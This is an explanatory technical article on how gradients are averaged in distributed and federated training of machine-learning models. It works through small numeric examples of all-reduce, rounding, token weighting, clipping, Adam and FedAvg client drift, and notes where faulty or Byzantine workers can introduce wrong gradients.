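# Averaging gradients in distributed and federated training, and where wrong gradients can enter

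## What averaging gradients does

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many machines at once. Usually each machine, or worker, has a copy of the model and its own share of the data, which it uses to compute a proposed correction to the model. The system averages the workers' corrections, updates the shared model with the result, and repeats the cycle, often many thousands of times. The same scheme works for a company that owns every machine in one building and for a group of hospitals that will not show each other their records. Its weakness is that the average includes whatever the workers send, even a correction from a failing chip or from a participant who wants the model to learn something false.

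### Loss, gradient and update

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Write x for the whole list. The loss measures how badly the model does. On one example it is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the right one, and on a whole training set it is the mean of those numbers. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter: a slope of 3 means that raising the parameter by a tiny amount raises the loss by three times that amount. The aim is a lower loss, so each update steps against the gradient:

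x(t+1) = x(t) − γ·g

Here x(t) is the list of parameters after t updates, g is the gradient, and γ, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step.

Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through the entire training set at every step. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a review, gives a simple argument against doing this. Suppose the training set consists of ten copies of a smaller set. Computing the exact gradient over the large set then takes ten times as much work as over the small one, and the result is identical. Real data rarely repeat this exactly, but large datasets contain a good deal of near-repetition. Practitioners therefore draw a random sample of examples, called a minibatch, for each update and use its gradient in place of the exact one. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

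*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models are usually trained with Adam, a relative of SGD. Adam rescales each parameter's step using a running record of past gradients. It does this after the workers have averaged g, so the averaging itself is unchanged.

### Two workers and four examples

A simple example is a model with a single parameter x, which predicts a number b by multiplying an input a by x. The loss on one example is half the squared error, ½(xa − b)², whose slope with respect to x is a(xa − b). Currently, x = 1, and each of two workers holds two examples.

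| Worker | Input a | Right output b | Model's output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | +2 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 4 | −12 |

Worker A's mean gradient is −3 and worker B's is −5, so their average is −4. A single machine with all four examples would sum their gradients to −16, divide by four and also get −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves x from 1 to 1.4, and the mean loss on the four examples drops from 2.25 to 1.15.

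The agreement is no accident of the numbers. For n workers with m examples each,

(1/n) · Σ over workers [ (1/m) · Σ over the worker's examples of ∇ℓ ] = (1/nm) · Σ over all nm examples of ∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient on one example. The two sides are the same sum in a different order, so the identity holds for a model of any size, up to rounding in the arithmetic. An operator can cut a large minibatch into pieces, send the pieces to different machines, and end up with the update one enormous machine would have made. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, used this to train an image classifier on 256 graphics processors with 32 images each, a minibatch of 8,192. Training took one hour, against 29 hours on eight processors with a minibatch of 256, and the accuracy was the same. They did have to raise the learning rate in proportion to the minibatch, and to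 ramp it up slowly at the start.

The identity holds only under certain conditions, and breaking them produces a wrong gradient even without an attacker. The workers must hold equal numbers of examples. If worker A had the first three examples and worker B only the last, their means would be −1.33 and −12, and the plain average would be −6.67 instead of −4, because one example out of four would carry half the weight. Weighting each worker's gradient by the amount of data behind it corrects this. For language models, that amount is measured in tokens, the word fragments the models read.

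Each worker must also average its losses, not sum them. The documentation for PyTorch's *DistributedDataParallel*, a software module that averages gradients across machines, warns that with summed losses on M machines, the gradient is M times smaller than on one machine with the whole batch. In the example, the workers would compute −6 and −10, which average to −8, while one machine would compute −16.

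A subtler condition is that the loss on one example must not depend on the other examples in the batch. Batch normalisation breaks this condition because it rescales a network's internal values using their mean and spread over the batch. Goyal and colleagues fixed the number of images per worker at 32 and computed these statistics separately on each worker, so that adding machines did not change the loss being minimised.

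### Why the average is a better estimate

If the four examples above are the entire training set, the exact gradient is −4. A worker that draws one of them at random computes a gradient of −2, −4, +2 or −12 with equal probability. A quarter of the time, this gradient has the wrong sign and would move x down when it should go up. Over many draws, the gradients average out to −4, so each one is an unbiased estimate of the exact gradient. Their standard deviation, the typical size of the error, is about 5.1.

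If n workers each draw independently and average their reports, the average is still unbiased, and its typical miss is smaller because independent errors partly cancel. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent errors add, so a sum of n reports has variance nσ², where σ is the standard deviation of one report. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n and standard deviation σ/√n. In the example, averaging over four workers reduces the typical miss from 5.1 to about 2.5, and averaging over a hundred reduces it to about 0.5.

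This derivation depends on the workers' reports being independent. If every pair of reports has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which never falls below ρσ² however many workers join. In the extreme case, two workers load the same file by mistake, and the second adds computation but no information. Goyal and colleagues recommend a single random shuffle of the training data for each pass, divided among all the workers, and warn that getting this wrong can noticeably change the results. Shuffled examples are not quite independent, because none can appear twice in one pass, but within a minibatch this is harmless and makes the sampling error slightly smaller.

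The square root also means that halving the noise takes four times the data. According to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, using a minibatch much smaller than the training set takes about as much total computation for the same progress as a longer series of single-example steps. The main benefit of using many workers is therefore faster training.

Merrill and colleagues measured how large a batch can get before averaging more gradients stops being useful for two open language models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, which have roughly one and seven billion parameters. They started short branches from checkpoints of the original training runs, trained each branch on two billion tokens with a different batch size, and looked for the largest batch that did not make the loss noticeably worse. That size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off around 4,096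 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens per update. Gradients added beyond this limit are correct but mostly wasted. When the researchers increased the batch size in step with the limit, OLMo 1B reached a slightly better loss than in its original run, with 43% fewer updates.

Small errors in each parameter can add up to a large error in the whole gradient vector. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) give the typical distance between a gradient averaged over m data points and the true gradient as σ√(d/m), where d is the number of parameters and σ is the noise in each. They assume normally distributed noise of equal size in every parameter, which is optimistic because gradients on language data have more extreme values. With a billion parameters and a million data points, the distance is about 32σ. Honest gradients from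 different workers can therefore be far apart even when their average is useful, so any method that detects false vectors by their distance from the others must allow for this spread.

### The assumption underneath

The argument for averaging assumes that every vector is an unbiased estimate of the same gradient. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) formalize this by assuming that the correct workers' vectors are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient. Workers satisfy this condition if they draw every example uniformly and independently from the same pool of data.

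If the workers are honest but their data differ, each estimates the gradient of its own loss, and the average estimates the gradient of the mean of those losses. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) sets up the problem this way, with a separate data distribution for every worker. The average is still a sensible direction to step against, though it may not suit any particular worker. El-Mhamdi and colleagues regard identical data as an unrealistic assumption for most large models, since people finish a sentence such as "vaccines are" in different ways. Collecting more text from each person won't remove that difference, because more data reduces only sampling noise.

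If one of n workers is dishonest or faulty and sends a vector with error e, the average is off by e/n. A large n shrinks an error of fixed size, but a worker free to send anything can make e as large as it likes. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single such worker can set the average to any vector. Averaging also does not help when many workers share the same error, because errors that point the same way do not cancel.

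### Who holds the data

In centrally run training, one operator holds all the data, shuffles it, splits it into batches and runs every worker. The workers usually sum their gradients among themselves, without a central machine, using a procedure called all-reduce. In federated learning, the participants keep their data and send only gradients or model changes to a server, which combines them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines federated learning partly by the requirement that each participant's raw data stay where they are.

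The participants in federated learning may be a few organisations, typically 2 to 100, training a model together on medical or financial records, or they may be a large number of phones. Google trains models for its Gboard keyboard on phones this way, and Apple has done so for its QuickType keyboard. Avent and colleagues give a typical population of a million to ten billion devices for the phone case. Between 50 and 5,000 of them take part in each round, and at least 5% of those drop out before it ends. In both cases, a participant often takes several training steps on its own data before it sends anything, so the server averages changes in the model, which are not strictly gradients.

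The last section's assumption of "the same gradient" is much harder to satisfy in federated training. A central operator can satisfy it by shuffling the data, because any worker can read any part of it. The operator can also give a suspicious batch to a second worker and compare the results. A federated server can do neither, because the data is divided among its owners before training begins, and recomputing a participant's gradient would require the records that federated learning is meant to keep from the server. With phones, the server typically can't even keep a record of past behaviour, since it has no lasting identifier for a device and will probably see each one only once in a training task.

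### Honest and Byzantine workers

An honest worker follows the procedure correctly on its real data, while a Byzantine worker may send any vector. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) introduced the term with a story about generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. The story stands for a computer system in which malfunctioning parts send contradictory information to the rest, so the term has covered faults as well as malice from the start.

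Wrong gradients can enter without an attack. Blanchard and colleagues list stalled processes and skewed distribution of the data among the practical causes of Byzantine behaviour, and their model treats a worker that sends nothing as having sent a vector of zeros. In the two-worker example, if B sends nothing and the server fills in a zero, the average becomes −1.5 instead of −4 and x moves to 1.15 instead of 1.4.

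The formal definition deliberately assumes the worst. Blanchard and colleagues let the Byzantine workers know the server's rule for combining vectors, see what the honest workers send, and coordinate with each other. Only the server is assumed to be trustworthy. A defence that works under these assumptions also works against a broken chip, but one designed to catch broken chips may be useless against an attacker who has studied it. Guarding against the worst case may reduce accuracy even when there is no attacker.

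Ruan and colleagues count data poisoning, the planting or altering of training examples, as one source of Byzantine workers, and the primer *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2023) likewise includes machines with corrupt data. This classification fits federated learning, where a participant's bad examples stay with that participant and its vector is the one to distrust. In centrally run training, however, shuffling spreads the planted examples across all the workers, and each computes a correct gradient on the data it was given, so the classification fits poorly.

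## Averaging gradients inside one training cluster

In centrally run training, an optimizer is the rule that turns the workers' averaged gradient into a change in the parameters. *Apertus* (2025) describes one such run, which trained an open Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters. The run began on 2,048 GPUs (graphics processors) with 8.4 million tokens per update, and the developers later doubled both numbers. It took about 1.1 million updates to process 15 trillion tokens. At full size, each GPU processed 723 tokens per second, so each update took a little under six seconds.

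### From the batch to each worker's gradient

A model with 70 billion parameters is too large to train on one GPU, so each worker is a group of GPUs that share one copy of the model. Late in the Apertus run, the developers extended the length of text the model could handle. At first, they spread each copy over 32 GPUs and ran 64 copies in parallel, so each copy processed 32 sequences of 8,192 tokens from a 16.8-million-token batch. Some models need far larger groups. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes a model with nearly a trillion parameters that takes 384 GPUs per copy.

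Each worker runs the model on its sequences and computes the loss (the forward pass). It then works back from the last layer to the first, computing the slope of the loss for every parameter (the backward pass). The backward pass reuses intermediate results of the forward pass, and storing these for all the sequences at once may take more memory than the GPUs have. The worker therefore splits its share into micro-batches, runs both passes on one micro-batch at a time, and adds up the gradients without changing the parameters in between. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation page *Gradient accumulation*, each device adds up gradients over four micro-batches of eight examples each, for an effective batch of 32 per device.

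Accumulation also saves communication, because the machines exchange gradients once per update instead of once per micro-batch. According to *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), this was the key to efficiently scaling the training of a family of chemistry models to 512 GPUs. The final run still used only 40 GPUs, because very large batches made poor use of the data.

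The effect of averaging also depends on which sequences share a batch. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model whose software at first cut long documents into consecutive sequences, so one document could fill several places in a batch. This made the gradients correlated, which makes averaging less effective. The developers switched to a large buffer of documents and drew each stretch of text from a random one. In small experiments, this cut the gap between the worst micro-batch loss and the mean by 46%. Without the buffer, they needed a batch seven times as large to get the same gap. In the full run, the gap shrank by a factor of 4.2, though the data mixture changed at the same time.

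### Summing across machines

A gradient's size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bytes per number (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, *The Life of a Token*, 2026). For 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 140 gigabytes per worker per update.

The most direct way to sum gradients is to use a parameter server, a machine that receives every worker's gradient, combines them, updates the parameters and sends the new ones back. With 64 workers, it would receive about 9 terabytes per update and send out as much. Operators can split the parameters among several servers to spread this load. Because the server holds each worker's gradient separately before combining them, it can compare them to look for wrong ones.

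All-reduce combines gradients without a server. *T3* (2024) describes ring all-reduce as one of the most bandwidth-efficient versions and therefore the most common. The machines form a ring, and each splits its gradient vector into as many chunks as there are machines. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) works through an example with four machines. Here, a1 is chunk a of machine 1's gradient, and A is the finished sum a1 + a2 + a3 + a4.

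| Step | 1 sends to 2 | 2 sends to 3 | 3 sends to 4 | 4 sends to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 | b2 | c3 | d4 |
| 2 | d4+d1 | a1+a2 | b2+b3 | c3+c4 |
| 3 | c3+c4+c1 | d4+d1+d2 | a1+a2+a3 | b2+b3+b4 |
| 4 | B | C | D | A |
| 5 | A | B | C | D |
| 6 | D | A | B | C |

In the first three steps, each machine adds its own chunk to whatever arrives and passes the result on. After step 3, machine 4 adds a4 to the partial sum it just received and holds the finished sum A, while machines 1, 2 and 3 hold B, C and D. In the last three steps, the finished sums travel round the ring unchanged until every machine has all four. Each machine then divides the sums by four.

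With four machines, each has sent six quarter-vector chunks, or 1.5 vectors. With n machines, there are (n − 1) + (n − 1) steps and each machine sends 2(n − 1)/n vectors, which is less than two for any n. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) cites a proof by Patarasuk and Yuan that in any all-reduce at least one machine must send that much. The number of steps can be reduced, which matters because every step adds a delay. *Optimal, Non-pipelined Reduce-scatter and Allreduce Algorithms* (Träff, 2024) gives a method whose summing phase takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. For 1,024 machines, that is 10 rounds, compared with 1,023 for the ring.

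The Apertus network gives each GPU 25 gigabytes per second. Sending nearly two 140-gigabyte vectors over a single link would take 11 seconds, about twice as long as a whole training step. With each copy of the model spread over 32 GPUs, every GPU exchanges only its own part of the gradient, and the time drops to about a third of a second. Software can also start sending the last layers' gradients while the backward pass is still working on the earlier layers. The Apertus developers cut delays further by grouping small messages into fewer large ones.

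Machines in the ring pass on partial sums, so the only part of another worker's gradient that a machine receives unmixed is the chunk its neighbour sends in step 1. If one worker's gradient is wildly wrong, the error is already inside a sum when it reaches most of the cluster. A machine could also alter a partial sum before forwarding it. To compare workers, an operator has to collect their gradients separately or build checks into the all-reduce.

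Other exchange methods let machines see individual workers' inputs. *SignMuon* (2026) contrasts all-reduce, which returns one combined result, with all-gather, which gives every machine each worker's input. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a Chinese language model, describes a method in between for part of the model, in which each machine collects all the workers' versions of the chunk it is responsible for and sums them itself. Each machine can therefore compare the workers on its own chunk, but not on the others.

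### Sharding the optimizer

The first half of the ring, called reduce-scatter, is useful by itself. Träff defines it as an operation that leaves the summed vector divided among the machines, with one part on each. A machine that holds the finished sum for a quarter of the parameters can update that quarter and then send round the new parameters instead of the gradient sums. The traffic is still 1.5 vectors if parameters and gradients take the same number of bytes, and each machine needs to store the optimizer's records only for its own part.

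Those records are large. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, and training in 16-bit arithmetic usually adds a 32-bit copy of the parameter itself. At four bytes each, these three values take up 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. One of the Nvidia B200 GPUs described in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) has 192 gigabytes of memory. Fully sharded data parallelism also divides the parameters and gathers each layer only when a machine needs it, which saves more memory but increases traffic.

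Large runs often combine the two ways of summing. Trinity Large was trained on 2,048 GPUs in 16 groups of 128. Each group held one complete set of parameters, divided among its GPUs, so the GPUs first reduced gradients within their group and then summed each part across the 16 groups. Sharding also scales well. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) went from 384 to 12,288 processor units with a sharded optimizer and kept about 90% of the ideal speed.

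### Waiting for slow workers, or not

In synchronous training, all workers compute their gradients at the same parameters, and none can start the next step until the sum is complete. The slowest worker therefore limits the speed of every step. *From Detection to Recovery* reports on a cluster of 63 machines with eight GPUs each, where 60 machines were training and three were in reserve. The batch was 13,440 examples, or 28 for each of the 480 GPUs in training. One slow machine was enough to stall the entire job.

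In asynchronous training, workers don't wait for one another. Each worker sends its gradient to a parameter server as soon as the gradient is ready, the server applies it immediately, and the worker fetches the latest parameters and starts again. But other workers have usually changed the parameters by the time a gradient arrives, so the gradient is stale, meaning that it was computed from older parameters than the ones it updates.

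The four examples from the first section show the effect. Their mean gradient at any x is 6.25x − 10.25, which is zero at the best value, x = 1.64. Suppose two workers both start at x = 1 and compute the exact gradient, −4, so there is no sampling noise. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first worker's update moves x to 1.4. A fresh gradient there would be −1.5 and would move x to 1.55, but the second worker's stale gradient of −4 moves it to 1.8, past the best value.

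A stale gradient is biased because every example's gradient was computed at an earlier version of the model, so averaging over more data does not remove the error. The error grows with the distance the model has moved since then. The usual remedy is a smaller learning rate. In this example, training with fresh gradients converges for any learning rate below 0.32. The limit falls to 0.16 if every gradient is one update old, and to about 0.004 if 64 workers take turns, which makes each gradient 63 updates old. The asynchronous run makes 64 updates in the time of one synchronous update, so at these limits the model moves about as far in total either way. The gain from asynchronous training is then the time saved by not waiting for slow machines.

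Asynchronous updates can also change how much each worker's data affects the model. A worker that runs twice as fast as another contributes twice as many gradients. This is harmless if all workers draw from the same shuffled pool, but if a slow worker always receives the longest documents, its data will have too little influence.

### What rounding loses

Much of the arithmetic in most large models uses BF16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256. If a thousand workers each have a gradient of 1.0 and a BF16 running total passes from one to the next, the total stops at 256, and the average comes out as 0.256. *ZipCCL* (2026) describes this as large numbers swallowing small ones and gives it as a reason training software often sums gradients in FP32, a 32-bit format with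 24 significant binary digits.

Sending gradients in 16 bits harms training much less than adding them in 16 bits. *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025) reports a case where two mathematically equivalent ways of arranging a backward pass trained very differently. The gap disappeared when the machines added gradients in 32 bits, even though they still sent them in 16. In the *DeepSeek-V4* method, the machines round gradients to BF16 before sending them, which halves the traffic, and then add them in FP32. They round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average, so the errors tend to cancel in the sum.

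Errors that all go the same way are more dangerous than errors of random sign. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces a training failure to rounding errors that accumulated in one direction, although the rounding rule is unbiased on random data. *FORGE* (2026) argues that the optimizer's running averages do not dilute the error from rounding each gradient to BF16 (up to about 0.4% relative error), because each error enters with a small weight but stays for many steps. That is true of an error that repeats with the same sign, but errors of random sign would partly cancel. The measured effect was small. A 124-million-parameter model ended with a loss of 3.20 without this rounding and 3.22 with it, and in further training of six larger models the average difference was within 0.001.

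### Dividing by the right number

After workers sum their mean gradients, dividing by the number of workers gives the wrong average if they hold unequal amounts of data, as the first section showed. Suppose worker A has 100 tokens with a mean gradient of 1.0, and worker B has 900 tokens with a mean gradient of 2.0. The mean of the two means is 1.5, which gives each of A's tokens nine times the weight of each of B's. The mean over all 1,000 tokens is (100 × 1.0 + 900 × 2.0)/1,000 = 1.9.

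In ordinary pretraining the difference is slight, because software packs text into sequences of equal length and nearly every token counts towards the loss. In later stages, the number of tokens that count can differ widely between workers. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe teaching the Apertus models to handle images and sound. They excluded image and audio tokens from the loss in most of the training. They also trained on long documents with a few questions inserted, where only the answers count. They estimate that in such examples of 262,144 tokens, about 0.05% of the tokens, or roughly 130, contribute to the loss. If one worker had such an example and another had an ordinary text of the same length, a plain mean of means would give each answer token about 2,000 times the weight of a text token.

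In October 2024, developers found this mistake in the gradient accumulation code of widely used training libraries. The code computed the mean loss over the tokens in each micro-batch, then averaged those means. Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, a report from the makers of the fine-tuning library Unsloth, credit Benjamin Marie with rediscovering the problem, which someone had already noticed in 2021. Daniel and Michael kept the effective batch at 16 examples and split it in different ways, from one batch of 16 to 16 batches of one. The results should have been the same, but the training loss was higher with more accumulation steps.

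Removing the division by token counts made all the loss curves coincide. Accumulating in 32 bits to test for rounding error, the initially suspected cause, made no difference. The error also changed the trained weights. The distance between weights trained with accumulation and weights trained on the full batch grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of accumulation steps rose, and the fix reduced this distance by more than a factor of ten.

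Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes the fix to its Transformers library, which adds up the losses of all tokens in all the micro-batches, then divides once by the total number of tokens, not counting the padding that fills up short sequences. The fix took a few lines of code and shipped within about a day. The fault had been there for some time, and muellerzr (2024), in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, wrote that Unsloth's report implicated most training frameworks. None of the published tests measured whether the affected models gave worse answers, so the practical harm is uncertain.

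Daniel and Michael also offer a proof that the faulty method always gives a higher loss. The proof assumes that every sequence has the same total loss whatever its length, which makes the loss per token higher for short sequences. When short sequences instead have a lower loss per token, the faulty method gives a loss that is too low. If the numbers in the example of A and B stand for losses, it gives 1.5 instead of 1.9. An operator therefore can't rule out the error just because the loss looks good. A better test is to run the same examples with different numbers of accumulation steps and see whether the gradients match.

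The same error can occur between machines, since standard software divides by the number of workers regardless of how many tokens each one has. To correct for this, the workers can first exchange their token counts, which takes one number per worker. Each worker then sums its token gradients, multiplies by the number of workers and divides by the total token count. In the example, A sends 2 × 100/1,000 = 0.2 and B sends 2 × 1,800/1,000 = 3.6, and the ordinary average is 1.9.

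A developer can define the loss so that every token counts equally, or so that every conversation does, which keeps long answers from dominating. The fault in 2024 was that the weights depended on how the software happened to split the batch.

### Clipping and rescaling the average

Most training software limits the length, or norm, of the averaged gradient before using it. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If it exceeds a threshold c, the software multiplies the whole vector by c/norm. With a threshold of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose norm is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). When the gradient is sharded, each machine adds up the squares for its own part, and a second, small all-reduce adds these sums together.

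Clipping the averaged gradient limits the size of the step but doesn't change its direction, so it gives little protection against a worker that sends a wrong gradient. If three workers send (1, 0) and a fourth sends (0, 1,000), the average is (0.75, 250). Clipping this to a norm of 1 gives roughly (0.003, 1), a step of ordinary size that points almost entirely in the direction of the fourth worker's gradient.

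The optimizer then rescales what is left. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square:

m(t) = β₁·m(t−1) + (1 − β₁)·g

v(t) = β₂·v(t−1) + (1 − β₂)·g²

x(t+1) = x(t) − γ·m(t)/(√v(t) + ε)

β₁ and β₂ are slightly below 1 and set how much weight the averages give to past gradients, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The full method also includes a correction that matters only in the first steps. If one parameter's gradient is always 0.001 and another's is always 10, both move by about γ per update, because m equals √v for each.

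Adam therefore hides some mistakes. If a wrong divisor makes every gradient a hundred times too large, m and √v both grow a hundredfold and the step hardly changes, although gradients exceed the clipping threshold far more often. Averaging means taken over unequal token counts causes an error that does not cancel, because it varies in size from batch to batch and changes the gradient's direction.

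Another consequence is that a single wrong gradient has lasting effects. If a parameter has a steady gradient of 1, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, one unclipped gradient of 1,000 makes the next step about three times the usual size. Because m decays gradually, the spike moves the parameter by a total of about thirty ordinary steps over the next few dozen updates. After that, √v is still about 30, so correct gradients move the parameter at a small fraction of their normal rate, and recovery takes thousands of updates.

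The Apertus developers used AdEMAMix, a variant of Adam that adds a third, much slower running average. They found that this addition made it more sensitive to the clipping threshold. They chose a threshold of 0.1, which clipped gradients at almost every step, and noticed no harm to the finished model. With their settings, the slow average retains a gradient's contribution for around 10,000 updates and has eight times the weight of the fast one. Most of a gradient's total influence therefore comes long after the batch that produced it.

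Several recent large models, including *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), Trinity Large and Simpson's trillion-parameter model, use the Muon optimizer for most of their parameters and another method for the rest. Muon treats the gradient of a layer as a matrix and evens out its strength across directions, whereas Adam rescales each number separately. Muon needs the gradient of a whole matrix at once, which conflicts with sharding, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes a way of assigning parameters to machines that avoids this conflict. Sirovatka and colleagues say that Muon can make good use of larger batches than Adam. Their batch grew from about 100 million to 134 million tokens, roughly eight times the limit that Merrill and colleagues measured for OLMo.

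### Checking that the copies agree

In synchronous training, all copies start with the same parameters, receive the same average and apply the same rule, so they should remain identical bit for bit. Rounding does not prevent this. In a ring, one machine finishes the sum for each chunk and the others copy the result, so all have the same rounding errors. To check that the copies agree, workers can periodically compare short checksums of their parameters. A mismatch indicates that something went wrong after the averaging, such as a hardware fault or a machine loading an old checkpoint (a saved state of the run).

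It is harder to verify a run by repeating it, because the result depends on the order of addition. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. A ring with a different number of machines adds in a different order, so an honest repetition on another cluster can produce different bits. *CertiSum* (2026) describes two remedies. One is to use the same order of addition however the machines are arranged, and the other is to add in a format wide enough to avoid intermediate rounding, so that the order doesn't matter. Healthy machines of the same kind produce identical results when the compiler fixes the order of instructions, as *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) confirmed for 15 machines.

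Copies of the model can agree on a wrong average. If a wrong gradient enters before the sum is computed, every copy receives the same wrong result and all the checksums match. In the Apertus run, the loss once came out as NaN, the code for an undefined number. The developers suspected a hardware failure, went back to a saved checkpoint and repeated the steps. They saved a checkpoint every 250 updates, so at full scale a rollback lost at most about 24 minutes of training. A NaN is easy to notice because any sum that includes one is also NaN. A wrong gradient of ordinary size would have gone into the model without that signal.

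## Averaging updates from machines that keep their own data

The GPUs in the Apertus run exchanged gradients every six seconds over links of 25 gigabytes per second. A phone can't do this because its uplink is slow, it usually joins only while charging on wi-fi, and it takes part in a few rounds a day at most. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning for such machines, which they call clients. They assumed an upload speed of at most one megabyte per second. Computing on the phone takes almost no time compared with uploading, so their method has each client do more computation between messages.

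### One round, step by step

The simplest version is federated SGD. Each round goes as follows:

1. The server picks a random set of clients.
2. It sends them the current model x.
3. Each chosen client k computes g_k, the mean gradient over all n_k of its examples.
4. The client sends back g_k and n_k.
5. The server weights each gradient by n_k/n, where n is the number of examples the chosen clients hold together, and updates the model: x ← x − γ · Σ (n_k/n) · g_k.

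The weights make the result equal to the gradient a single machine would compute from all the data, because multiplying a mean gradient over n_k examples by n_k/n gives the sum of their gradients divided by n. In the first section, a worker with three of the four examples had a mean gradient of −1.33 and a worker with one had −12. Adding them with weights of ¾ and ¼ gives −4, the same as on a single machine.

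The clients can also take the gradient step themselves and send back the resulting model. The averaging weights add up to one, so averaging the models after one step each gives the same result as averaging the gradients first. With two examples each and a learning rate of 0.1, worker A would move from 1 to 1.3 and worker B from 1 to 1.5. The mean is 1.4, the same as the central update.

Federated averaging, or FedAvg, lets each client take many such steps before it sends a result to the server. A client makes E passes over its data in minibatches of B examples. With 600 examples, five passes and minibatches of ten, it takes 300 steps. It then sends the updated model or just the change, which the server treats as a pseudo-gradient.

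In the published pseudo-code, n is the total number of examples across all clients, although only some clients take part in each round. If the server picks ten of 100 equal clients and averages their models with weights based on this n, the weights add up to 0.1 and the new model's parameters are a tenth of their proper size. The server must divide by the number of examples used to compute the updates it received. The mistake is milder when the server averages changes to the model instead of whole models, because it only shortens the step.

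A neural network can store the same skill in many different arrangements of its parameters, so averaging two trained networks can produce a bad one. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images. The average was much worse than either network when they started from different random parameters, but much better than both when they started from the same ones. FedAvg depends on this shared starting point, so the server sends every client the same model at the start of each round.

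Updates can reveal a user's data even when the raw data stays on the user's machine. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a model whose input is a list of which words occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal which words the user typed. Secure aggregation protects privacy by hiding individual updates from the server, but it also hides any wrong ones, a trade-off discussed in a later section.

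### Why several local steps give a different answer

After one step in the example above, worker A is at 1.3 and worker B is at 1.5. If both take a second step before averaging, A moves to 1.525 and B stays at 1.5, the minimum of its own loss. Their mean is about 1.51, whereas two central steps would have reached 1.55. The second gradients are correct, but each worker computed its gradient at its own model instead of the shared one.

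Over many rounds, averaging locally trained models can lead training to the wrong point. Suppose two clients of equal weight have the losses ½x² and 2(x − 1)², which are lowest at 0 and 1. Their slopes, x and 4(x − 1), cancel at x = 0.8, which is the joint optimum. But if each client trains until its own loss is as low as possible, they report 0 and 1, and the server averages these to 0.5. The joint optimum is closer to 1 because the second client's loss rises four times as steeply around its minimum. The average doesn't reflect this difference because fully trained clients report only where their minimums are.

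With fewer local steps, the model settles somewhere in between. For a local learning rate of 0.1, the resting points are:

| Local steps per round | Where the model settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.50 |

The mean loss of the two clients is 0.20 at the joint optimum and 0.31 at 0.5. This error, which researchers call client drift, is a bias, not noise, so more rounds or more clients of the same two kinds do not reduce it. A lower local learning rate does. With a rate of 0.01, ten local steps lead to 0.78 instead of 0.60, but each round makes much less progress.

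The bias in this example arises because the clients' losses have different minima and also differ in steepness. Different data alone need not cause it. If the losses were ½x² and ½(x − 1)², full local training would bring the clients to 0 and 1, and averaging would give 0.5, which is the joint optimum.

Unequal numbers of local steps cause a similar bias even when the steepness is the same. If two clients have losses ½x² and ½(x − 1)², and the first takes ten steps per round while the second takes one, the model settles at 0.13 instead of 0.5. FedAvg has this problem when every client makes the same number of passes over its data, because a client with twice the data then takes twice as many steps and also gets twice the weight. While the steps are small, that client has about four times as much influence on the model as the other. Giving all clients the same number of steps avoids this.

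### Reducing the drift

One remedy, used in FedProx, is to add a proximal term to each client's loss. The term, (μ/2)(x − x_sent)², penalizes distance from the model the server sent, which keeps each client's model closer to it. In the two-client example with full local training, μ = 1 moves the resting point from 0.5 to 0.62, and μ = 10 moves it to 0.76. The penalty also slows convergence. Each round leaves 35% of the distance to the resting point with μ = 1, and 81% with μ = 10.

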